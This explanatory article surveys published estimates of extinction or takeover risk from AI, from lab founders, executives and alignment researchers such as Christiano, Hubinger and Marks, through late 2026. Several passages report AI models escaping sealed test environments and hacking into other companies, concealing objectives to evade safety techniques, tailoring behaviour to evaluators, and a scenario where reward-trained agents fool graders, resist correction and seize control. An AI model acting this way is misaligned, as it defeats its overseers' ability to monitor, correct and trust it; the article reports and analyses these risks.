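These three founded DeepMind together in 2010, and all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. None of them has a well-known current percentage.

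Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared on Fridman's podcast the month after Pichai and got the same question. He said he had no p(doom) number, because giving one would imply a precision that isn't there. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and said that alone was sobering. His reason was that nobody knows how capable AI will become, how quickly it will improve or how controllable it will be.

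Hassabis's "non-negligible" is more informative than "non-zero", which is true of the probability of almost any event. It means that the risk is large enough to affect what people should do, and for an outcome as bad as extinction, even 0.1 percent would be enough. So he has ruled out very low estimates and left everything else open. His objection to precision is fair against a figure like 17 percent, but someone who can't defend an exact figure can still give a range, such as 1 to 30 percent.

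Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, gave an estimate in 2011. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who was sending questions to AI researchers, had asked him for the probability of human extinction as a result of badly done AI. Legg replied that it depended on the time horizon. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

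Legg's answer is more specific than most of the later ones because it gives both an outcome, extinction, and a time frame, one year after a particular event. It is also conditional on somebody building AI badly, so anyone who expects developers to build it well would give a lower overall probability. The answer is fifteen years old and is poor evidence of what Legg thinks in 2026, but it shows that one of DeepMind's founders considered extinction a serious possibility about a year after the company started.

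In September 2023, four months after signing the statement that called extinction risk from AI a global priority, Suleyman, who now leads Microsoft's AI division, told *MIT Technology Review* that talk of existential risk had been "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical problems, such as privacy and bias. A risk can deserve governments' attention and still take up too much of the conversation, though the word "bonkers" fits awkwardly with the statement he signed. In December 2025, he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might run away from human control. He gave no probability on any of these occasions.

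### Emmett Shear

Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman and before Altman returned. His earlier statements about doom got a lot of attention that week. In a podcast interview a few months before, he had put his p(doom) between 5 and 50 percent and compared the worst outcome to a bomb that destroys the universe. He had also argued that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, it should be slowed to 1 or 2 rather than stopped.

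Shear's range, 5 to 50 percent, is identical to Legg's from 2011. The odds are 1 to 19 at the low end and even at the high end, a factor of 19 apart, and someone who has to make a decision can't use both. The midpoint is 27.5 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal steps, gives about 19 percent. The range probably means that Shear didn't know the probability but firmly believed it wasn't as low as 1 percent.

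Shear later co-founded Softmax, an alignment start-up. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, still includes him among the dozens of public figures in its *List of p(doom) values*.

### A low estimate: Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun is near the bottom of PauseAI's list, just above the entry for the yearly risk of a shark attack, with the note "less likely than an asteroid". He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.

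If he meant that literally, the probability is tiny. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet and one in ten from AI.

In early 2024, LeCun told *Time* that it is a fallacy to think an intelligent system will want to take control. He argued that even among humans, the smartest people are not usually the ones who most want to dominate others. He said that if somebody did build a badly behaved AI, smarter and better-behaved ones would stop it, as the police stop criminals. He has also argued that it is too early to worry. In May 2024, he wrote that researchers needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people. He compared people who worry now to somebody in 1925 demanding rules for jet airliners. Engineers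 made jets safe by building and improving them over decades, and he expects AI to be made safe the same way.

His first argument counters the view that intelligence brings ambition, but not the more common worry that power would be useful to a system with almost any goal. The police comparison holds only if the well-behaved systems really are well behaved, which alignment researchers are unsure about.

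The argument that dangerous AI is still far off has become less convincing. By September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and another had escaped OpenAI's sealed test environment and broken into a different company's computers. Altman told *Fortune* that the escape was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call. The ability to break into computers has more bearing on the risk of a takeover than the ability to get onto a kitchen shelf, a task at which LeCun could still say a cat would beat these systems.

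It is also hard to argue the risk down to one in a million. Suppose LeCun were 99 percent sure that his reasoning was right, and thought the risk would be only 1 percent if it was wrong. The overall risk would still be at least 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, a hundred times Ord's figure for asteroids. To go lower, he would need to be almost certain about a technology that has surprised nearly everyone who works on it, including Altman, who didn't expect the Navier–Stokes result so soon. LeCun's remark about asteroids is probably a colourful way of saying "negligible". A reader can reject one in a million and still agree with him that 10 percent is far too high.

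### Anthropic's warning to investors

In autumn 2026, Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" but gave no probability. Reuters saw the prospectus in late September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), and Anthropic made it public on 26 October.

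The warning is in the prospectus's section on risk factors. US securities rules require a company selling shares to describe the main risks of the investment. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus left out an important fact, while listing a risk that never happens does little harm, so lawyers have a strong incentive to include everything that might plausibly go wrong. Ordinary prospectuses therefore contain long lists of possible misfortunes, from new competitors to the departure of key staff, and readers don't generally treat them as forecasts.

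The law doesn't set a minimum probability for disclosure either. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event matters to investors depends on its probability and its magnitude together. Extinction has about the largest magnitude available, so a company might have to mention it at odds that would be trivial for, say, a warehouse fire. (Nobody would be left to sue over extinction itself, but shareholders could certainly sue after a smaller disaster.)

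Even so, Anthropic's warning is unusual. Reuters noted that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. The key sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, is more careful than the headlines. In it, Anthropic reports, without quite endorsing, concerns from people inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could pose these risks if developers don't use appropriate safeguards.

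Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and may fail to work as intended, so the condition in the earlier passage is not a remote one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports two more admissions. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how aligned they are may decline. The harm from a catastrophic AI incident could also be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. These admissions are more informative than the line about existential risk because they describe specific weaknesses that a company would rather not publicize.

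The length of the section is weaker evidence. Reuters counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages (31 percent), compared with about 38 of 277 (14 percent) in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. But Musk, who runs SpaceX, has put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent, so the number of pages evidently doesn't reflect what the person in charge believes.

In the table, "none" means that the speaker gave no time horizon.

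| Who | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Number or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2023 | The "bad case" | None | "lights out for all of us" |
| Altman | July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None | "very low"; refused a number |
| Altman | September 2026 | Extinction | 2030 or ten years; unclear | Didn't know how to estimate it; 10, 8 or 6 percent all unacceptable |
| Altman | October 2026 | End of civilisation | None | Non-zero |
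| Musk | March 2024 | End of humanity | None | 10 or 20 percent |
| Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None | 10 to 20 percent |
| Musk | February 2025 | "Annihilation" | None | 20 percent |
| Pichai | June 2025 | p(doom), undefined | None | Underlying risk "pretty high", but optimistic |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | p(doom), undefined | None | "non-zero", probably "non-negligible" |
| Legg | 2011 | Extinction from badly done AI | Within a year of human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
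| Suleyman | September 2023 | Existential risk | None | "a completely bonkers distraction" |
| Shear | 2023 | p(doom), at worst the loss of everything | None | 5 to 50 percent |
| LeCun | Undated | p(doom), undefined | None | "less likely than an asteroid" |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | "catastrophic or existential risks" | None | "could", without adequate safeguards |

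## What have alignment researchers inside the labs said?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that he thought AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing all humans within a decade. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest. The post came a few weeks before the press reported on Anthropic's prospectus, which describes this kind of risk without giving a number. Unlike most of the company heads, Hubinger gave both an outcome and a time horizon, but within three weeks journalists had changed both in their reports.

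### Why Jacob Coxon resigned

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

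He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He didn't call the safety work at either company fake, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his view as that the work is inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems.

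Coxon gave no probability. In his most quoted sentence, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. This seems to conflict with his complaint that people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, so he probably had Anthropic mainly in mind, along with senior people elsewhere. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If so, lab leaders' public statements understate their worry, though nobody outside those private conversations can check.

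Some critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon had little reason to exaggerate for Anthropic's benefit. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He also told her that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

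### What Hubinger meant by more than 10 percent

According to the text in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Hubinger's reply began "Jacob is correct here" and continued, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc restated the last part more strongly, saying that the company is not on a path to finding a plan, whereas Hubinger's wording leaves open the possibility that it will succeed.

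He also said that the risk from current models was low. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. So nearly all of his 10 percent comes from systems that nobody has built yet, and his estimate depends partly on how soon he expects somebody to build them. As a hypothetical example, if he gave superintelligence a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years and thought that nothing weaker could kill everyone, his figure would imply a risk of at least 17 percent if it did arrive (0.1 ÷ 0.6).

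Hubinger gave no breakdown of this kind. He also didn't explain how extinction would happen, as the BBC noted in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He worries that companies may soon build something that nobody knows how to align. But without a breakdown, people who disagree with him can't tell whether they disagree about the speed of progress, the difficulty of alignment, or the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone.

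"More than 10 percent" is also only a lower bound, so someone who believes 11 percent and someone who believes 80 percent could both truthfully say it. Hubinger himself seems to have once been at 80 percent. A participant in an online argument in 2023 recalled him giving that figure about a year earlier, before he joined Anthropic. The two figures are hard to compare, so they don't show that he has become much more optimistic. The recollection is second-hand and includes no time horizon or definition of doom, while the 2026 figure covers only extinction within ten years. Someone could hold both views if they expected humanity to lose control at some point but thought it much less likely that everyone would be dead by 2036. Hubinger may also have chosen 10 percent because it was high enough to alarm people and low enough for most of his colleagues to accept.

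Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which suggests that he did not adjust his figure for what other experts believe. This adjustment can be large. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is more than 50 percent before it and 10 to 20 percent after it, according to a table on the Sizzltek wiki. If Hubinger's figure is unadjusted, it is fairer to compare it with Hinton's figure of more than 50 percent than with the 10 to 20 percent that newspapers used.

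### How the estimate changed in the retelling

VandeHei and Allen introduced the warnings by writing that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon used roughly that time frame, but Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to September 2036. If his risk were exactly 10 percent and spread evenly over the period, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4 percent. He would probably put it lower, since he considers today's models fairly safe.

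Maxwell (2026), writing for the local news site SFist in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounded "more than 10 percent" down to 10 and wrote that the danger applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post had no such condition. The condition matters because a 10 percent risk is much less frightening if it applies only when companies neglect safety than if it remains when they are trying their best.

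Three weeks after the post, a photo caption in The Straits Times reported the estimate as a greater than 10 percent probability that AI "could kill humans within the next decade". The caption omitted the word "all" before "humans", so it described something that has already happened, since self-driving cars have killed people.

### What his colleagues and his employer said

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, also supported Coxon. Speaking for himself, he wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. He gave no percentage. "Similarly bad outcomes" presumably includes permanent disempowerment, so his statement covers more outcomes than Hubinger's estimate. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according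 to Lichtenberg.

One reason Marks gave for his concern is that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards ...". He also pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked. He thinks developers carry on anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

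He also claimed that among lab staff in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." One possible explanation is that senior people have seen unreleased models and internal test results. Another is that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more cautious company, so its earliest recruits were probably already worried about AI, and they have had the most time to be promoted. If that is the main reason, senior staff would be more concerned even if nobody at Anthropic had learned anything alarming since joining.

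Anthropic didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson's later reply that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". It also reports that the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. The spokesperson said Anthropic would support a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to pace its releases. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson neither adopted nor disputed Hubinger's estimate.

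Anthropic had already assessed one of the dangers Hubinger had in mind. According to Maxwell, Anthropic said in an August safety report that there was a low risk of highly capable AI carrying out research and development on its own with catastrophic results. It also said that it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". This is compatible with Hubinger's post, because a low risk from this year's models doesn't imply a low risk over ten years of accelerating progress.

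Staff at other labs also commented. Zeteo collected statements from nine current and former researchers, including Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind. Wolfe accepted that literal extinction was possible. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both labs, wrote that "we will have to act despite uncertainty". Zeteo's writer mockingly paraphrased this as gambling humanity on a coin toss, but nothing in Irving's words implies a 50 percent probability. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

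### Earlier warnings and estimates

Researchers had been resigning with warnings for years, but most of them gave no probabilities. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, writing that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg counts 6.1 million views for Leike's post and about one million for Sharma's. Both figures are a small fraction of Coxon's audience, although Leike had led much of OpenAI's alignment work and was far better known in the field than Coxon.

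Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing, since many Americans were already angry about data centers by September 2026. He also mentions the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Because true claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, a hundred million views are no evidence that Coxon was right or knew more than Leike did.

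Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked at OpenAI until 2024, has been more willing to give figures. He put the probability of catastrophe at about 65 percent around 2021, before he joined the company, and later raised it to 70 percent. He considered anyone with an estimate below about 20 percent very unreasonable. He thinks a hostile superintelligence wouldn't need exotic technology such as nanotechnology, because it could succeed with persuasion, hacking, engineering and warfare, all of which people already use against each other. His argument is therefore harder to dismiss by doubting futuristic weapons, but it doesn't show that the system would be hostile, and a 70 percent estimate depends heavily on that.

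Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, has broken down the risk without giving a total. In a 2023 interview summarised by AI Impacts, he attributed only about half of the existential risk from AI to misalignment, and thought that misuse and other causes mattered too. On his view, doubling an estimate of the risk from misalignment gives roughly the total, as long as the risks are small. Hilton also said, almost three years before the break-ins that Marks cited, that he knew of no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time.

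Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that some people at the company were very pessimistic and others optimistic, but that they broadly agreed they should take the entire range seriously. An organisation with such varied views can plan sensibly by preparing for the bad cases without assuming them, but it can't honestly report a single p(doom) for the company. If half the staff believed 2 percent and the other half 60 percent, the average would be 31 percent, which none of them believed.

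| Who | Employer at the time | Date | Outcome | Horizon | Number or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Not yet at OpenAI | About 2021 | Doom, undefined | Unclear | 65 percent |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, until 2024 | By 2024 | Doom, undefined | Unclear | 70 percent |
| Hubinger | Not yet at Anthropic | About 2022 | Doom, undefined | Unclear | 80 percent, second-hand |
| Hubinger | Anthropic | September 2026 | All humans die | Ten years | More than 10 percent |
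| Coxon | Anthropic, resigning | September 2026 | "kill us all" | End of the decade | "could" |
| Marks | Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction or similarly bad | Next few years | "could" |
| Sharma | Anthropic, resigning | February 2026 | Unspecified | None | "the world is in peril" |

### A researcher who thinks extinction isn't worth discussing

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works at neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, replied to the September warnings in his newsletter, Interconnects. He puts the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but he takes smaller disasters seriously, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and biological attacks. He thinks the labs don't watch their own models closely enough. He also considers Coxon sincere.

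Lambert disagrees with Hubinger about recursive self-improvement. He expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In his view, current models are superhuman at some kinds of mathematics and programming but weak in intuition and creativity, and people still have to build the models and decide who gets the computers. He therefore expects AI to speed up AI research much less than lab insiders expect. He grants that these insiders have forecast AI's progress better than he has, but denies that this makes their next forecast right.

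A reader objected that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, without any recursive self-improvement. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks models must improve themselves before people can lose control of them. It is a weaker reply to Lambert's claim about extinction, because killing eight billion people would take many more steps than breaking into a software company. The more important disagreement is whether AI systems will soon be able to take those steps, and both men could change their minds depending on how much research AI does over the next few years.

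Lambert's phrase is as vague as the company heads' phrases. Most people would consider even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction worth discussing. To give a figure as low as LeCun's, Lambert would have to be extremely confident that insiders with a better forecasting record are wrong about self-improvement.

### Who chooses to publish a number

An average of these figures would not represent the views of lab staff, because the people who published them chose to speak. Most of those who spoke in September did so in support of a colleague who had resigned over the danger. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand has little reason to announce it in that setting.

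The effect can be large. If 900 of a lab's 1,000 employees put the risk at 1 percent and the other 100 put it at 30 percent, the true average is 3.9 percent. If 18 employees from the first group and 30 from the second publish their estimates, the published average is about 19 percent, nearly five times the true average, even though everyone has been honest.

Many alignment researchers chose the work because they already thought AI was dangerous, so their agreement that it is dangerous is unsurprising. That doesn't make them wrong, and they have studied the question more than almost anyone. Their colleagues who work on making models more capable may know just as much about the technology and worry less, or may have thought less about the danger.

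Lambert thinks the atmosphere at the labs makes this worse. He and his friends find that people there, especially at Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgment. That would also mean that Hubinger, Marks and Benton are not three independent witnesses, since they work at the same company and presumably discuss the subject with each other. But VandeHei and Allen think it would be reckless to ignore people who have seen models that the public hasn't.

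Other pressures keep worried people quiet. An employee who announces a high estimate may embarrass the company, annoy their boss and reduce the value of their shares. Kirsch wondered publicly whether his post would get him into more trouble. If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears for the press, some of the most pessimistic people in the industry may have published only mild statements or nothing at all. Simply lowering the average therefore would not correct it.

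In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan. Because they chose to sign, they may not represent lab employees as a whole, and, as with the 2023 statement, a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is. Lambert, who knows many lab employees, thinks a substantial group share Coxon's views but isn't sure whether they are a majority.

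## How did Paul Christiano's estimates change between 2023 and 2026?

Paul Christiano's views are easier to follow than most people's because he has given separate probabilities for separate outcomes since 2023. By the end of 2026, he thought an AI takeover could happen within months. His probabilities don't clearly show whether he also thought advanced AI had become more dangerous or only closer.

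Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of the models' answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later evaluated AI models for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

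### Three probabilities in April 2023

On the Bankless podcast in late April 2023, Christiano gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead. He also gave a roughly even chance of "doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level, as Fortune (2023) reported. Some listeners misinterpreted these figures, so he published a fuller set on LessWrong in a post called *My views on "doom"*:

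- 22 percent for an AI takeover
- 20 percent for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete
- 46 percent for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years

He could believe all three because the outcomes overlap. A takeover that kills most people counts towards all three figures, while one that most people survive counts towards the 22 and the 46 percent but not the 20. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a post that turns his estimates into diagrams, also reproduces the smaller probabilities he built them from. They fit together like this:

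| What goes wrong | Most humans die | Most humans survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism or similar, without a takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

By Christiano's estimates, most people would still be alive in more than half of the futures he counted as ruined (26 of 46 percentage points). He thought their survival would depend mainly on whether the AI systems cared about humans at least a little.

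He also split the 22 percent for takeover into 15 percent for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7 percent for a later takeover if those systems don't take over but build smarter ones.

Christiano warned readers to treat all of these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15 percent estimate had much to do with his work. He didn't recommend deferring even to that one, and definitely not to the others. A move from 22 to 30 percent over three years would be smaller than these daily swings, so it would hardly count as a change of mind.

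In the comments, he put the chance that human-built systems would take over at more like 50 percent than 15 if nobody made any effort to avoid it. He called this condition seriously ambiguous, partly because it is hard to separate government regulation from precautions companies would take anyway.

### The estimates get a deadline

None of the 2023 figures was tied to a calendar date. The ten-year period would start when powerful AI arrived, whether that was in 2030 or 2070.

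When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano estimated the probability of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, 2026). These "all-things-considered" figures allow for efforts to prevent the disaster. They also imply that the annual risk rises, because after a first year at 4 percent, the next two would have to average about 6 percent each to reach 15 percent in total. He again said that he had no model behind the numbers and was only conveying roughly how big he thought the problem was.

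He sounded more alarmed in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton hosts (9 to 11 November; AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano started with what he called his most important sentence, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and he said that anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

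Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. He said a takeover would more or less end human self-determination even if everybody lived.

Christiano found it hard to say how high the risk was, but put it at "something like a coin flip" within three years if companies built AI as quickly as they could. He hoped that governments would slow development, but thought the risk would still be exceptionally high with realistic policies. He placed some of the risk within the next 6 to 12 months. He said that events in the field over the past few months were roughly what one might expect "shortly before something really bad would happen" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

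In an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Christiano for the risk of AI takeover within a year. Christiano answered that it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead. He also saw maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

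### How he gets from automated research to takeover

Christiano's argument begins with AI companies automating their own research. In his September statement, he noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to do all of this work within 18 months. His own forecast was much vaguer, from several months to several years.

Full automation could set off the recursive self-improvement that worries Evan Hubinger. Today a better training method gives a lab a better model but leaves it with the same human researchers. If the models are the researchers, a better method also gives the lab more or better researchers, and they find the next method sooner. However, each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and experiments need computer chips, which take time to make. Christiano considers the evidence very uncertain but thinks this feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles.

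If AI research is fully automated, Christiano thinks the first six months could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average speed of the past nine years. He believes this would produce superintelligence.

Nathan Lambert rejects this step when he predicts "lossy" self-improvement, and other forecasters disagree about it too. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. Christiano's estimate is closer to Kokotajlo's. If his one-in-three chance at full speed also held for a second year, the total would be 1 − (2/3)², or about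 56 percent, by late 2028.

Christiano doubts that people can be sure a superintelligence would do what they wanted, because labs train their agents with reinforcement learning. A grader scores the agent's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The agent might come to pursue the score itself, or something that usually goes with it. It could then get more of what it pursues by fooling the grader, hiding what it had done and preventing people from correcting it. Researchers have long known of this possibility, and Christiano thinks recent incidents show that it isn't just theoretical.

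Like Amodei, he doubts that testing will reliably catch the problem. He said in a lecture that models already adjust their behaviour to what an evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. According to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge that solution without yet knowing how to trust the systems that produced it.

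In Christiano's takeover scenario, as Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a rogue swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Christiano said in Toronto that such a system could also recruit human allies and spread confusion. The public might not support an attempt to shut it down because they might not know whether the AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing it.

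A lab that saw signs of danger could stop development, but Christiano thinks weak security would make stopping very risky. While the lab held back a dangerous model, someone could steal it or the methods for building it and continue the work. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the intruders had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. The US could have to choose between continuing development it considered unsafe and letting an adversary continue alone.

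Christiano also thinks the labs might not notice when they need to stop, because their methods of assessing risk are probably too immature. He described a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their algorithms now, until they can protect those algorithms. Fixing security would take months, possibly 6 to 12.

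Christiano argues that the threat of theft is a reason to stop, because a lab that can't keep secrets is also doing research for its rivals. Supporters of faster development often argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. A drawback of his proposal is that rivals could use those 6 to 12 months to catch up through their own work. He accepts that few people share his view.

### Dividing 10 percent by one third

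Christiano hasn't said how likely a takeover would be if superintelligence arrived within a year, but his answers to Patel allow a rough calculation. Suppose that nearly all of the one-year risk comes from superintelligence. Then:

risk of takeover = chance of superintelligence × risk of takeover if it arrives

If the left side of the equation is 10 percent and the chance of superintelligence is one third, the remaining term is 0.1 ÷ 0.333, or about 30 percent. This is an inference from his figures, and he did not state it himself.

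This inference is shaky because the two figures depend on different conditions. The one-third chance is conditional on nobody slowing down, while the 10 percent seems to allow for some slowing, since he said the risk would be significantly higher at full speed. If the chance of superintelligence were only 20 percent once possible slowdowns are included, the same calculation would give 50 percent.

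The 10 percent could also be too high a starting point. Christiano said only that the risk was more like 10 percent than 1, which Constantin's headline rounds to "about 10%". His September estimate of 4 percent arguably fits that description, because 4 is four times 1, while 10 is only two and a half times 4. The interview therefore doesn't prove that he had raised his one-year estimate since September. If the starting point is 4 percent instead, dividing it by one third gives 12 percent.

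The coin-flip estimate is more informative about development at full speed. If a takeover within three years has a 50 percent chance and requires superintelligence, the risk once superintelligence arrives must be at least 50 percent. The risk would be higher if superintelligence had a good chance of taking longer than three years.

### Is AI closer, or also more dangerous?

| Date | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Estimate |
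|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takeover | None; mostly within ten years of powerful AI | All things considered | 22% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by systems that humans build | None | All things considered | 15% |
| April 2023 | Takeover by systems that humans build | None | No effort to avoid it | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
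| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Full speed | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | One year | No slowdown | About one in three |

Christiano gave estimates of 15 and 50 percent in both years. In 2023, he estimated 15 percent with efforts to prevent a takeover and 50 percent without them, and didn't specify a time frame. In 2026, he estimated 15 percent with realistic precautions and 50 percent at full speed, both over the next three years. The conditions are similar enough to suggest that the main change was the time frame, although making no effort to prevent a takeover isn't quite the same as going as fast as possible.

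His one-year estimates are also roughly what we would expect if he had changed only his view of when powerful AI will arrive. If he still thought, as in 2023, that the risk of takeover was 22 percent and that powerful AI was almost certain to arrive eventually, a one-in-three chance of it arriving within a year would make the one-year risk about 7 percent (0.22 ÷ 3). That is between his estimates of 4 percent in September and 10 percent in November.

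In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He thinks Christiano's picture, apart from the timing, is remarkably close to one he might have drawn in 2016.

But some evidence suggests that Christiano has become more pessimistic about the danger itself. The 15 percent in his September statement covers only the three years to September 2029, and superintelligence could easily take longer. His estimate for all time would also include any later risk, so it must be higher than 15 percent and may well be higher than the 22 percent he gave in 2023.

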